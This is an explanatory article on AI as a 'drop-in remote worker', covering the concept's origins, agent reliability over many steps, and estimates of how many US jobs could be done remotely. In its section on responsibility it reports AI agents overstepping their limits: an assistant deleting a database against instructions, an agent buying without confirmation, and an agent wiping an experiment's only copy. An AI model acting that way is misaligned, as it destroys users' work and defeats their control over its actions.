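# AI as a drop-in remote worker: the threshold, the forecasts of white-collar job loss and the evidence

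## What is a "drop-in remote worker", and where does the idea come from?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can do a whole remote job after ordinary onboarding, with no special setup by the employer. The phrase spread among AI forecasters after June 2024, and many of them now think white-collar employment would begin to fall quickly once such a system arrived.

An AI system is a drop-in remote worker for a post if it can do the job as well as the person it replaces, without the firm writing software or reorganising the department to suit it. Suppose an accounts clerk works from home, recording invoices, matching payments to accounts, checking colleagues' figures and writing to suppliers when bills look wrong. When the clerk leaves, the firm gives an AI system the same login, manuals and manager. The manager explains the house rules, corrects the first few weeks of entries and then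 turns to other work. The AI meets the definition if the accounts come out as well as before.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at $49,210 a year in May 2024, and it projects that their number will fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034. It still expects about 170,000 openings a year, all to replace clerks who move to another occupation or stop working. A firm that preferred an AI to a clerk could therefore often leave a vacancy unfilled instead of dismissing anyone.

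A drop-in remote worker is defined as an AI that does a whole job, remotely, with no special setup. It is easy to underestimate how much a whole job involves. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, describes a mixture of calculating, classifying, recording and verifying, and sometimes checking other people's work. An AI that records invoices but hands every discrepancy to a person has taken over some of these tasks but not the whole job. In the Financial Times article *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, O’Connor (2026) argued that predictions of automated office work show how little people appreciate what other people's jobs involve.

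"Remote" means that the work requires only a computer and an internet connection, so it doesn't involve robotics. A clerk who also signs for deliveries has a job that is only partly remote. "No special setup" means that the employer does roughly what it would do for a new employee, such as providing accounts, documents, introductions and correction, without first commissioning an engineering project.

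### Where the phrase comes from

Long before 2024, researchers were judging AI by whether it could hold down a job. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a program would pass only if it had at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. Like the idea of a drop-in remote worker, Nilsson's test concerned whole jobs, but it wasn't limited to remote work.

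Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that restriction. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described a "virtual human" that could do the range of remote work a human could do, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. Cotra needed a yardstick for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. A virtual human seemed sufficient for that, though not strictly necessary. The economist Nick Bloom, who studies working from home, made a similar distinction among jobs, singling out fully remote ones such as call-centre work and data entry as those at real risk (Thier, 2023, *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming for fully remote*).

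*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, released on 4 June 2024, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker". Near the start, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that AI would go "from a tool to something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements", and gave 2027 as the likely date. A later passage describes an agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, beyond answering questions) that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software, and works alone for weeks to finish a large project.

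Aschenbrenner used the term more loosely than much of the later writing does. He offered no formal definition and expected only "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". He also acknowledged that the improvements might not go far enough, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert colleagues.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner attributed recent progress in AI to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and what the essay calls "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep an already capable model from being useful. In the standard example, a person who had to answer a hard arithmetic problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and for years developers used language models this way. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought, raised its scores sharply without making the model any bigger.

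Another example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters liked the output of a small model trained this way as much as that of a model without this training that was more than 100 times its size. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software-engineering problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a program that organised its work into steps. On the evaluation group METR's own set of agent tasks, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and the same base model with better training, tools and surrounding software scored nearly 40%.

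These figures show that a fixed model can do several times more useful work when developers change what surrounds it, but not how far such gains can go. The word "hobbled" implies that the ability is already there but held back, and Aschenbrenner did claim that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence. If that is right, a drop-in worker needs a handful of engineering fixes. If some of the limits are instead gaps in ability, such as poor judgement about when to stop and ask, then a system with the obvious restraints removed would be fast and well equipped but still unable to keep the clerk's job. Aschenbrenner conceded that unhobbling was the hardest of the three sources to quantify.

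Aschenbrenner expected three changes in particular to turn the chatbot into a co-worker, starting with onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a bright recruit five minutes after arrival, who is of little use yet because they have not read the company's documents or message history or met the team, but who is valuable a month later. He proposed letting models take in very large amounts of text at once, so that they could absorb a firm's background as an employee does. The amount they could take in had already grown from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) with GPT-3 to more than a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

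The second change was the ability to work for long stretches. Aschenbrenner estimated that models in mid-2024 could reason coherently over only hundreds of tokens. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so hundreds of tokens equal a few minutes of work, a 40-hour week equals 240,000 tokens, and a project of several months equals millions. Models could already read long texts, but they became incoherent when writing them. Aschenbrenner thought that modest further training might teach them to plan, notice errors and try another approach.

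The supporting evidence was thin. In 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, Jones found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace ten times more during training. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if a similar ratio held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking on a task might match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner in a way that a month of bookkeeping does not, so the ratio may not carry over to such work.

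The last change was learning to use a computer, which Aschenbrenner considered the most straightforward of the three. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person shut in a box who could only exchange text messages. An AI co-worker would join video calls, search the web, send email, read shared documents and use ordinary applications through the same screens as everyone else. This change matters more than the other two for the "no special setup" condition, because a system that can use the clerk's existing software does not need a purpose-built connection to it.

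### What a drop-in worker is not

Unlike a drop-in remote worker, more familiar AI products leave a person responsible for the job and for noticing issues that nobody asked about. In an accounts department, a chatbot can explain how to treat a prepaid expense, but the clerk makes the entry. An assistant inside the accounting program can suggest a category for each invoice, but the clerk accepts or corrects it.

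Custom-built automation can go further. Engineers study how invoices move through the firm, write software for that process and add a model for the steps that involve reading or classifying. This may remove most of the clerk's work, but the firm pays for the design in advance and has to repeat the process for payroll, for expenses and when the supplier system next changes. Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in worker to be far easier to integrate.

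Some commercial products fall between these types. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform that lets companies "hire AI coworkers". Each one gets onboarding, its own identity and permissions, access to a computer and a memory of earlier work, which is close to Aschenbrenner's list. Yet the platform also connects a company's data warehouses, customer records and ticketing tools, and OpenAI sends its own engineers to work alongside the company's staff, which hiring a clerk would not require. OpenAI said that the intelligence of the models was not what held companies back, a claim that suits a seller of models. Its account of how much setup the agents still need is more persuasive, because it does not help sell the product.

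It may also be wrong to picture AI replacing workers like for like. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. He concluded that measuring AI against human abilities may be a poor guide to its usefulness or to how many workers it replaces. For instance, a firm might have its suppliers' systems settle bills directly with its own, leaving no clerk's job for a person or an AI to do.

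Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader idea than a drop-in remote worker. Open Philanthropy has used the term for AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A system that could replace an accounts clerk might be unable to do a tax lawyer's job, so a drop-in worker for one occupation need not be AGI. Aschenbrenner merges the two ideas in *Situational Awareness*, where he describes AGI as able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, meaning all jobs that people could do remotely. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, interpreted the claim similarly, as being about complex knowledge work at or above human level. A forecast that mentions drop-in workers may therefore refer to replacements for some jobs or for every remote job at once, and these would have vastly different effects on employment.

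### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Economists who study automation usually begin with tasks. A task is a work activity, such as matching a payment to an invoice, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for an employer. Automation means that AI does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means that AI helps the person do it better or faster. The same model can automate a clerk's task by posting invoices unattended, or augment the clerk by drafting entries for approval. Displacement happens when workers lose jobs, or do not get them, because AI does the work. Missed hiring is harder to see because young people whom nobody hires may leave the labour force and never appear in the unemployment figures, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in a March 2026 study.

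Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of that work people already use AI for. One widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, scores each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. A drop-in remote worker would make it unnecessary to build that additional software.

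Anthropic compared those scores with records of how people use Claude at work. It gave full weight to automated uses and half weight to augmenting ones, then averaged the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time spent on each. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks, while observed use covered 33%. The gap is partly an artefact, because the study had no data on work that people do with other companies' models, but some of it is real. For example, the theoretical scores rate authorising drug refills as fully within a model's reach, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

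Jobs that are highly exposed to AI will not necessarily be lost. Anthropic cited an earlier study, associated with the economist Alan Blinder, that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had continued to grow. The precedent is close because work that people can do from another country is largely work they can do from home.

### From capability to job loss

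Between an AI that could do the clerk's work and a fall in the number of clerks lie five links.

1. Capability: an AI system can do the job to the standard that the employer requires. This fails if the system copes with invoices but not with the supplier who disputes one.
2. Cost: the system, together with the human time that goes into supervising and correcting it, costs less than the worker. Supply matters too. Open Philanthropy counts AI as readily able to automate a share of tasks only if there is also enough computing power to run a copy in place of every person doing them.
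3. Adoption: employers put the system to work. Law, security rules, old software and plain caution can all delay this, even when the system is good and cheap.
4. Fewer workers per unit of output: employers use the system to produce the same amount with less labour. They may instead spend the hours it saves on checking its entries, or on chasing late payments that nobody had time for.
5. Lower employment: the total number of people in the occupation falls. It need not, if cheaper bookkeeping leads businesses to buy a great deal more of it.

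The last two links are easy to confuse. Employment equals the number of workers per unit of output multiplied by the amount of output. Suppose ten clerks handle 50,000 invoices a year and AI allows four to handle the same number. If the volume stays the same, six jobs disappear. If lower prices raise the volume to 125,000, the firm still needs all ten clerks, even though each invoice takes 60% less labour.

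Each link can hold or fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If every link had a four-in-five chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of the whole sequence would be about one in three. That figure doesn't cover all job losses from AI, because clerks could lose their jobs even if the first link failed. Software that does only 60% of the work of each of ten clerks cannot fill any one of their posts, but a firm that shares out the remaining tasks may need only four people.

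## What would an AI system have to do to count as one?

The first of those links, capability, depends on whether a writer has in mind one occupation or most of the work people do at a computer.

Opinions also differ on how good the system must be. The writer Daniel Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened* (2026), asked only that it replace an average knowledge worker, and gave the example of an administrator who isn't very good at writing reports. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), wanted an AI video editor that after six months would understand his channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would.

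Supervision and price matter too. A system whose every entry needs checking is much less of a drop-in worker than one that a manager looks in on once a week. An AI that did the clerk's $49,000 job for $200,000 a year would show that software can keep accounts, but few firms would buy it.

Two definitions cover this range, and "loose" and "strict" refer to them from here on.

- In the loose sense, a drop-in worker can do the whole job in at least one remote occupation about as well as an average worker there. A person may review everything it produces, but may not do part of the work for it, and the cost is irrelevant.
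- In the strict sense, a drop-in worker can do the whole job in most remote occupations, as well as a competent professional in each, with no more supervision than that professional would get, and for less than the wage.

Both kinds start with ordinary onboarding and no special setup. Neither has to match the best practitioner in the field, whom most firms could not hire.

### Using the software and finding out what is wanted

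The accounts clerk uses an accounting program, a spreadsheet, the bank's website, email and perhaps a supplier's ordering portal. A drop-in worker has to operate all of them through the same screens and logins, including a portal it has never seen.

Patel proposed a small business's tax return as a test. The AI would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and file it, and do all this as well as a competent general manager could in a week. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected something similar by the end of 2026. Patel doubted it, for three reasons. A model learning by trial and error might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Developers had no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. And advances in AI that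 look simple in hindsight have often taken years to get working.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a tax return breaks down into short steps, such as finding the right menu, and that developers can train and check an AI on each step separately. His argument is convincing for navigating software, but less so for judgements such as whether a missing receipt is worth another email, because developers can't quickly check whether the choice was right.

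In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for simulated environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. A model trained this way may suit a firm that uses Excel, but to meet the "no special setup" condition it would also have to work at a firm with a twenty-year-old stock system that nobody has simulated.

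Finding out what the employer wants is a separate skill. Miessler argued that companies had struggled to replace workers with AI partly because they didn't know what the work was and so couldn't give specific instructions. A new clerk fills gaps in the instructions by reading old correspondence and asking colleagues. An AI has to do the same and judge when to ask. Asking about every invoice would save the manager little or no work, while never asking would eventually lead to mistakes such as paying a bill twice.

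### Learning on the job

In his 2025 essay, Patel argued that the main obstacle was the models' inability to learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast that would tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. These short, self-contained tasks, with text as both input and output, should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. A person who started at that level would get better, but the models did not, because users could only keep rewriting the instructions.

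Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play Charlie Parker from written notes on what went wrong. Real students listen to the sound they make and adjust. Patel's human editors had improved in a similar way, by noticing small things about what pleased the audience, without anyone designing training for each part of their work. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Bricken had argued that even if progress stopped, companies would automate office tasks within five years, because data on those tasks was valuable and easy enough to collect.

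Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. This is a problem for any job that involves keeping track of work over months. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condensed long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it then often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

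Mowshowitz attributed much of this to technique. If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough to improve a model's suggestions, Patel can supply edited examples at the start of every session. Similarly, a programmer can record the reason for an improvement in a code comment. Firms also spend years training people, and hardly any had put comparable effort into an AI. In any case, Mowshowitz expected firms to build their work around what models could do instead of waiting for one that could fill a role designed for a person.

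Mowshowitz also quoted a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who denied that people and AI systems learn in fundamentally different ways. Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding good results. He said AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn the same thing, but were improving at both. He also thought that AI systems faced other obstacles in most useful tasks. In programming, models at that time could not match a person given three hours, which he thought was mainly because they were poor agents or easily confused.

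Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about the obstacle but expected it to be overcome sooner. He thought AI would speed up AI research once it could do the programming, and so would learn on the job years before 2032, the year by which Patel gave this even odds.

Patel adopted similar reasoning in November 2026, when he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's run of solved mathematical problems had changed his mind about how soon AI could match the best AI researchers. AI research, like mathematics, has many results that are easy to check, and he now expected automated research to pack so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

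He did not say that the obstacle had gone, and eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintained that the models still lacked basic learning abilities. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's opinion about one job, and he describes no trial. But he had just forecast superintelligence within about four years, so he had little reason to understate the models' abilities.

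### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, mistakes at different steps are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100. If closing the month's accounts took 100 steps, this AI would get them wrong in nearly two months out of three. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives an example with a lower success rate, in which 95% per step leaves about a 60% chance over ten steps.

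By the same formula, an AI that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) pointed out, gains that look marginal on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions. Their mistakes are not independent. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier ones. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, mostly in computer use and software engineering, and found that a wrong step made the next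 one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports that errors are linked across steps, and concludes that the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks.

Correcting errors can raise an agent's success rate. Suppose a checker catches a share c of the errors and repairs a share r of those it catches. It also questions a share f of the correct steps and spoils a share b of those it questions. The success rate per step then changes from p to p + (1 − p)cr − pfb, so checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, the condition given in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*.

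For example, suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, which gives it a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. A checker then catches 80% of its errors and repairs 90% of those. If the checker also flags 2% of correct steps and spoils a tenth of those, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 62%. If it flags 10% of correct steps and spoils the same share of them, the chance falls to 28%, so the agent would do better without the checker.

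If each step is checked well enough, the number of steps hardly matters. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes more than a million moves. Without checks, even a system that got each move right 99.99% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing without an error. This one did so by sampling several answers for each move and choosing among them by vote. Voting worked because each move had a right answer and the samples were rarely wrong at the same time. If five copies of a model misread a contract in the same way, a vote will select the wrong entry.

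How far agents outperform the formula therefore depends on the feedback they get. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake agents still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software-engineering agents tended to miss their own errors but recover anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. Agents operating computers more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Bookkeeping gives feedback on only some mistakes. A mistyped payment shows up when the accounts don't match the bank statement, but nothing flags an expense in the wrong category.

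Another AI can do the checking, though not yet very well. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and none found it in more than a third of cases. A much smaller model trained for the task did better, and using it to choose among several attempts raised the success rate on one set of computer tasks from 82% to 90%.

Employers also need to know which work will go wrong. Imagine two AI clerks that each process 80% of invoices correctly. One fails on every foreign-currency invoice and no others, so the firm can give those to a person. The other fails at random, so someone has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* on which the predictable clerk would score 1 and the random one 0.36. They tested 15 models, all older than GPT-6, for consistency, steadiness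 when conditions changed and how well the models' confidence matched their results. Over 24 months of releases, these qualities improved much less than accuracy.

### Colleagues, integration and responsibility

Much of a clerk's work arrives through other people, as when a salesperson promises a discount or a manager asks in passing why a bill is late. An AI colleague has to pick up this work wherever staff already talk. Anthropic's Claude Tag, available by July 2026, puts Claude into the messaging program Slack, where anyone in a channel can ask it to fix a software bug or turn a discussion into a document.

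Miessler was 85% sure that Claude Tag amounted to AGI by his definition, the replacement of an average knowledge worker. He thought the models were already good enough and lacked only a product that brought them into the company's work. Previously, skilled AI users would have needed weeks or months to gather the information to automate an administrator's job. In Miessler's imagined example, a manager now does it with one message, which asks Claude to read 13 years of the administrator's email, meeting transcripts and documents and then schedule all his tasks, and Claude finishes in 37 minutes.

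Miessler based this on the product's documentation and a company webinar, not on watching it do anyone's job. The webinar's advice to customers was to brief Claude like a capable new hire, but also to "verify the result". Installing it requires more access than most recruits need, because the firm has to connect its code, documents, data warehouse, and monitoring and ticketing systems.

Patel instead blamed the models themselves for the slow uptake of AI in large companies. If poor integration is the obstacle, the same model should become far more useful as soon as the firm connects it to its records. If the model can't learn on the job, it will be little better in its sixth month than in its second, and colleagues will still be correcting the same mistakes.

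Someone also has to answer for those mistakes. A firm can warn or dismiss a clerk who pays the wrong supplier, and in serious cases take the clerk to court. It can't do any of this to software, so the responsibility falls on a manager, the firm or the vendor. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list include an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleting a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator buying something without the user's confirmation. Rahman and colleagues describe a benchmark run, scored as a success, in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

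Human professionals make serious mistakes too. Mowshowitz recalled that accountants at a prestigious firm once left the city tax off his return, but he could at least ask them why. A drop-in worker need not be legally liable itself, but it has to stay within its authority, report its errors and keep a record of what it did so that a manager can reasonably answer for its work.

### Hard cases

An AI might do 95% of a clerk's job while one person reviews twenty copies of it. If the remaining 5% is approving payments, the person is only reviewing, and the AI is a drop-in worker in the loose sense. If the 5% is settling disputes with suppliers, which the AI cannot do, it meets neither definition. The effect on jobs is much the same either way. The remaining 5% of twenty jobs adds up to one full-time post, so the employer needs one clerk instead of twenty, or three if checking takes another 10%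 of the time each job used to take.

A customer-support agent that needed three months of integration is harder to classify, because a human recruit may also need three months to become useful. The answer depends on how the firm spent the time. If the AI read old enquiries and a supervisor corrected its replies, that was onboarding. If engineers connected it to the order database and wrote rules for refunds, the firm has bought custom automation, and the agent meets neither definition, however well it works. It could still displace many workers, since the firm pays for most of the integration once and can then run as many copies as it needs.

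An AI system that completes freelance projects has demonstrated only part of what a job requires. The client has already written the brief and collected the files, and the work ends on delivery. Such projects test skill with software and the quality of the result, but show little about whether the system can remember information over months or work with colleagues. Even a self-employed designer also has to find clients, agree the brief and chase payment.

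Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, look more like employees. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each dot has its own computer, works through apps that its user connects, learns how the user likes to work and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots can take on "ongoing responsibilities". Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that they can sign in to websites through a password manager but need the user's approval for purchases.

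If these descriptions are accurate, a dot has several of the abilities a drop-in worker needs. But it assists one person, who sets its goals, reviews its work and remains responsible for the job.

### Why there may be no single date

These requirements matter more in some occupations than in others. A programmer's work is mostly text, and failed tests expose many mistakes. A video editor relies on a sense of what an audience enjoys, which is hard to write down and slow to check. Even within one occupation, a clerk at a firm with well-kept records may be easier to replace than one whose manager never writes down many of the arrangements.

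AI will therefore probably cross the loose threshold one occupation at a time, and in some cases one employer at a time. It will cross the strict threshold when more than half of occupations qualify, which need not coincide with any unusual change in employment.

Many occupations could cross the threshold at about the same time if AI systems suddenly gained a general ability such as learning on the job. Patel expected models to become much more valuable once they could do this, because copies working in different jobs could pool what each had learned. But he expected a broken early version to come first, since AI companies have strong reasons to release any advance quickly.

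## How much paid work can be done remotely?

A drop-in remote worker, however capable, can take over only jobs that people could do entirely through a computer. Estimates of the share of US jobs that qualify range from about a tenth to more than three-fifths. They differ mainly because some researchers count jobs that people could do from home, some count jobs that people do from home now, and others count all jobs in broadly mental occupations.

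### Jobs and tasks

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written early in the pandemic. The two economists inferred which jobs could be done from home using surveys in which workers describe their working conditions, because the O*NET database does not record this directly. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its average respondent used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most respondents worked outdoors every day. Using employment counts, they then estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for about 46% of all wages, which implies that they paid about 45% more on average than the rest.

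This method counts a job as remote unless a survey answer rules it out. Teaching therefore counts as remote, and many teachers did teach by video in 2020. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2025 only 4.2% of people at work in education, training and library occupations worked from home for all their hours.

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tried to identify which work AI agents might soon take over, as a step towards estimating their effect on economic growth. Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or in person, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks were labelled remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

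The gap between 37% and 13% surprised Barnett, who suggested that it arose because the two studies had different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted lower standards, so a video appointment counted as seeing the doctor even if the care was worse.

The two figures also have different units. Dingel and Neiman give a share of jobs, which weights each occupation by its number of workers, while Barnett's 13% is a share of occupations, which counts them all equally.

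Barnett estimates that 34% of tasks can be done remotely but only 13% of occupations can, because one in-person task among an occupation's five most important is enough to disqualify it. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, less than 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵) would have all five remote. The actual share is almost thirty times higher, so remote tasks must cluster heavily in certain occupations.

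A drop-in worker has to do the whole job, so Barnett's count of occupations is a better guide to its reach than the count of tasks. The occupation count is still rough. It ignores every task ranked below fifth, so a clerk who occasionally signs for deliveries could qualify, and it relies on a 2024 model's labels, which were only lightly checked. The 34% is more useful for questions about automating individual tasks, regardless of who keeps the job.

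### Who works from home now

In March 2026, 35.7 million Americans (22.6% of those at work) did at least some of their paid work from home, and 16.5 million (10.5%) did all of it there, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In July the shares were 22.2% and 11.0%, according to WFH.team's *U.S. telework participation by worker and job characteristics* (2026), which republishes the bureau's tables. In a separate survey by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nick Bloom and Steven Davis, a similar share of full-time employees, 11%, were fully remote in May, according to FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

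These figures depend on what employers allow as well as on the work. The share of federal employees who teleworked fell from 40% to 12% in fiscal 2025, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal telework participation fell 73% in fiscal 2025, OPM report says* (2026). Most of those who stopped teleworking presumably did the same work in an office.

An accounts clerk who commutes to an office and spends the day in the accounting program counts as a remote worker here, because the clerk's location doesn't affect whether an AI system could do the work. The telework figures leave that clerk out. There may be many such people. Roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, and Barnett raised the possibility that people normally go to the office for a small gain in productivity, even though their tasks don't require it.

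The telework figures also include some people whose jobs can't be done remotely, because the bureau counts anyone who worked at home for pay. That would include a childminder working from their own living room.

Another approach is to ask employees whether they could work at home. The share who could rose from 29% in 2017–18 to 36.9% in 2024–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019) and *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*. The second figure almost exactly matches Dingel and Neiman's, but this may be partly luck, because someone who could work at home only one day a week might also say yes. The share probably rose because video meetings and shared files became normal and managers got used to them. The tasks themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in seven years.

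### "Cognitive" and "white-collar" work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger group in its model of how AI might affect jobs and growth by 2030. The model divides the workforce into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. The cognitive occupations employed 62.4% of US workers in 2025.

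AI use at work is concentrated in the cognitive occupations, which averaged 0.22 on Anthropic's measure of observed use, compared with 0.01 for the others. That is a good reason to separate them in a model of AI's effects, but many of these jobs are done in person. About 32 million of the 98 million people at work in the group are in education, sales (which includes shop staff) or healthcare jobs such as nursing and surgery. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, a third of the whole group did some paid work from home and about 16% did all of it there. The shares were 65% and 36% in computer and mathematical occupations, but 13% and 5% among healthcare practitioners.

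Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any two-way split is a simplification. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the paper for general readers, suggests that displaced programmers may have to retrain for jobs less exposed to AI, such as nursing. But nurses are also in the model's cognitive group, so a programmer who became a nurse would not leave that group.

Public debate is more often about "white-collar" jobs. The bureau's telework tables have no such category, but the term generally means management, professional, sales and office work, which is nearly the same as "cognitive" work. Unlike remote work, it includes people who have to be present, such as surgeons, head teachers and hotel managers. It leaves out a few people who work at a computer but fall into another official group, such as medical transcriptionists, whom the government classes under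 healthcare support. Of the 35.4 million people who did paid work from home in 2025, only about 2.6 million were outside the white-collar groups.

### What the choice does to a headline

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will eliminate one in ten remote jobs and doesn't define "remote". The table shows what this would mean for each group, based on the 157.8 million people at work in March 2026.

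| Who counts | Share of people at work | Number of people | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do all their paid work from home (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 10.5% | 16.5 million | 1.7 million |
| People who do at least some of it from home (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 22.6% | 35.7 million | 3.6 million |
| People who could do their whole job from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 58 million | 5.8 million |
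| People in "cognitive" occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | 62.4% | 98 million | 9.8 million |

In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). If everyone who lost a job kept looking and nobody found another, a loss of 1.7 million jobs would raise the rate to about 5%, and a loss of 9.8 million to nearly 10%. The November figures imply total employment of about 165 million, including people away on holiday or sick leave. Using that total would make the last two rows about 5% larger.

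Barnett's 13% doesn't belong in the table because it is a share of occupations. If those occupations were of average size, they would employ roughly 20 million people, not far above the 16.5 million who already work entirely from home. The two groups may not be the same people, and the 20 million rests on a guess about occupation size. Still, about 15 to 20 million is a more defensible estimate than 58 million for the jobs a drop-in worker could take over as they stand. The 58 million figure depends on employers permanently accepting pandemic arrangements. The 15 to 20 million may be too low if many office-based clerks and analysts don't really need to be in the office.

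### Jobs that are partly remote

Most remote tasks probably belong to jobs that also require some work in person. If the 13% of occupations whose top five tasks are all remote were entirely remote, and every occupation had the same number of tasks, those occupations would account for 13 of the 34 percentage points in Barnett's count of remote tasks. The other 21 points, about three-fifths of all remote tasks, would be in occupations with at least one important in-person task.

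An employer could still give those tasks to AI by splitting up the jobs. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse who checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI might take over the charting and ordering, but it can't bathe a patient. In Anthropic's account, the nurse then spends more time talking with patients. A hospital short of money might instead divide the remaining work among fewer nurses.

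Splitting a job has drawbacks, because its tasks often depend on each other. A nurse who goes to take a patient's temperature may also notice that the patient looks worse. Firms face the same problem when they decide which parts of a job to send abroad.

Job losses among nurses or office managers could therefore be real displacement without showing that a drop-in worker had arrived.

### Countries that sell remote services

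The share of jobs that people could do from home is similar in Norway, another rich country. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, asked paid online raters to read international descriptions of each occupation's tasks and judge whether people could do them at home. Combined with Norwegian employment data, the ratings implied that people could do about 38% of jobs from home. Dingel and Neiman applied their own classification to other countries and found lower shares in poorer ones.

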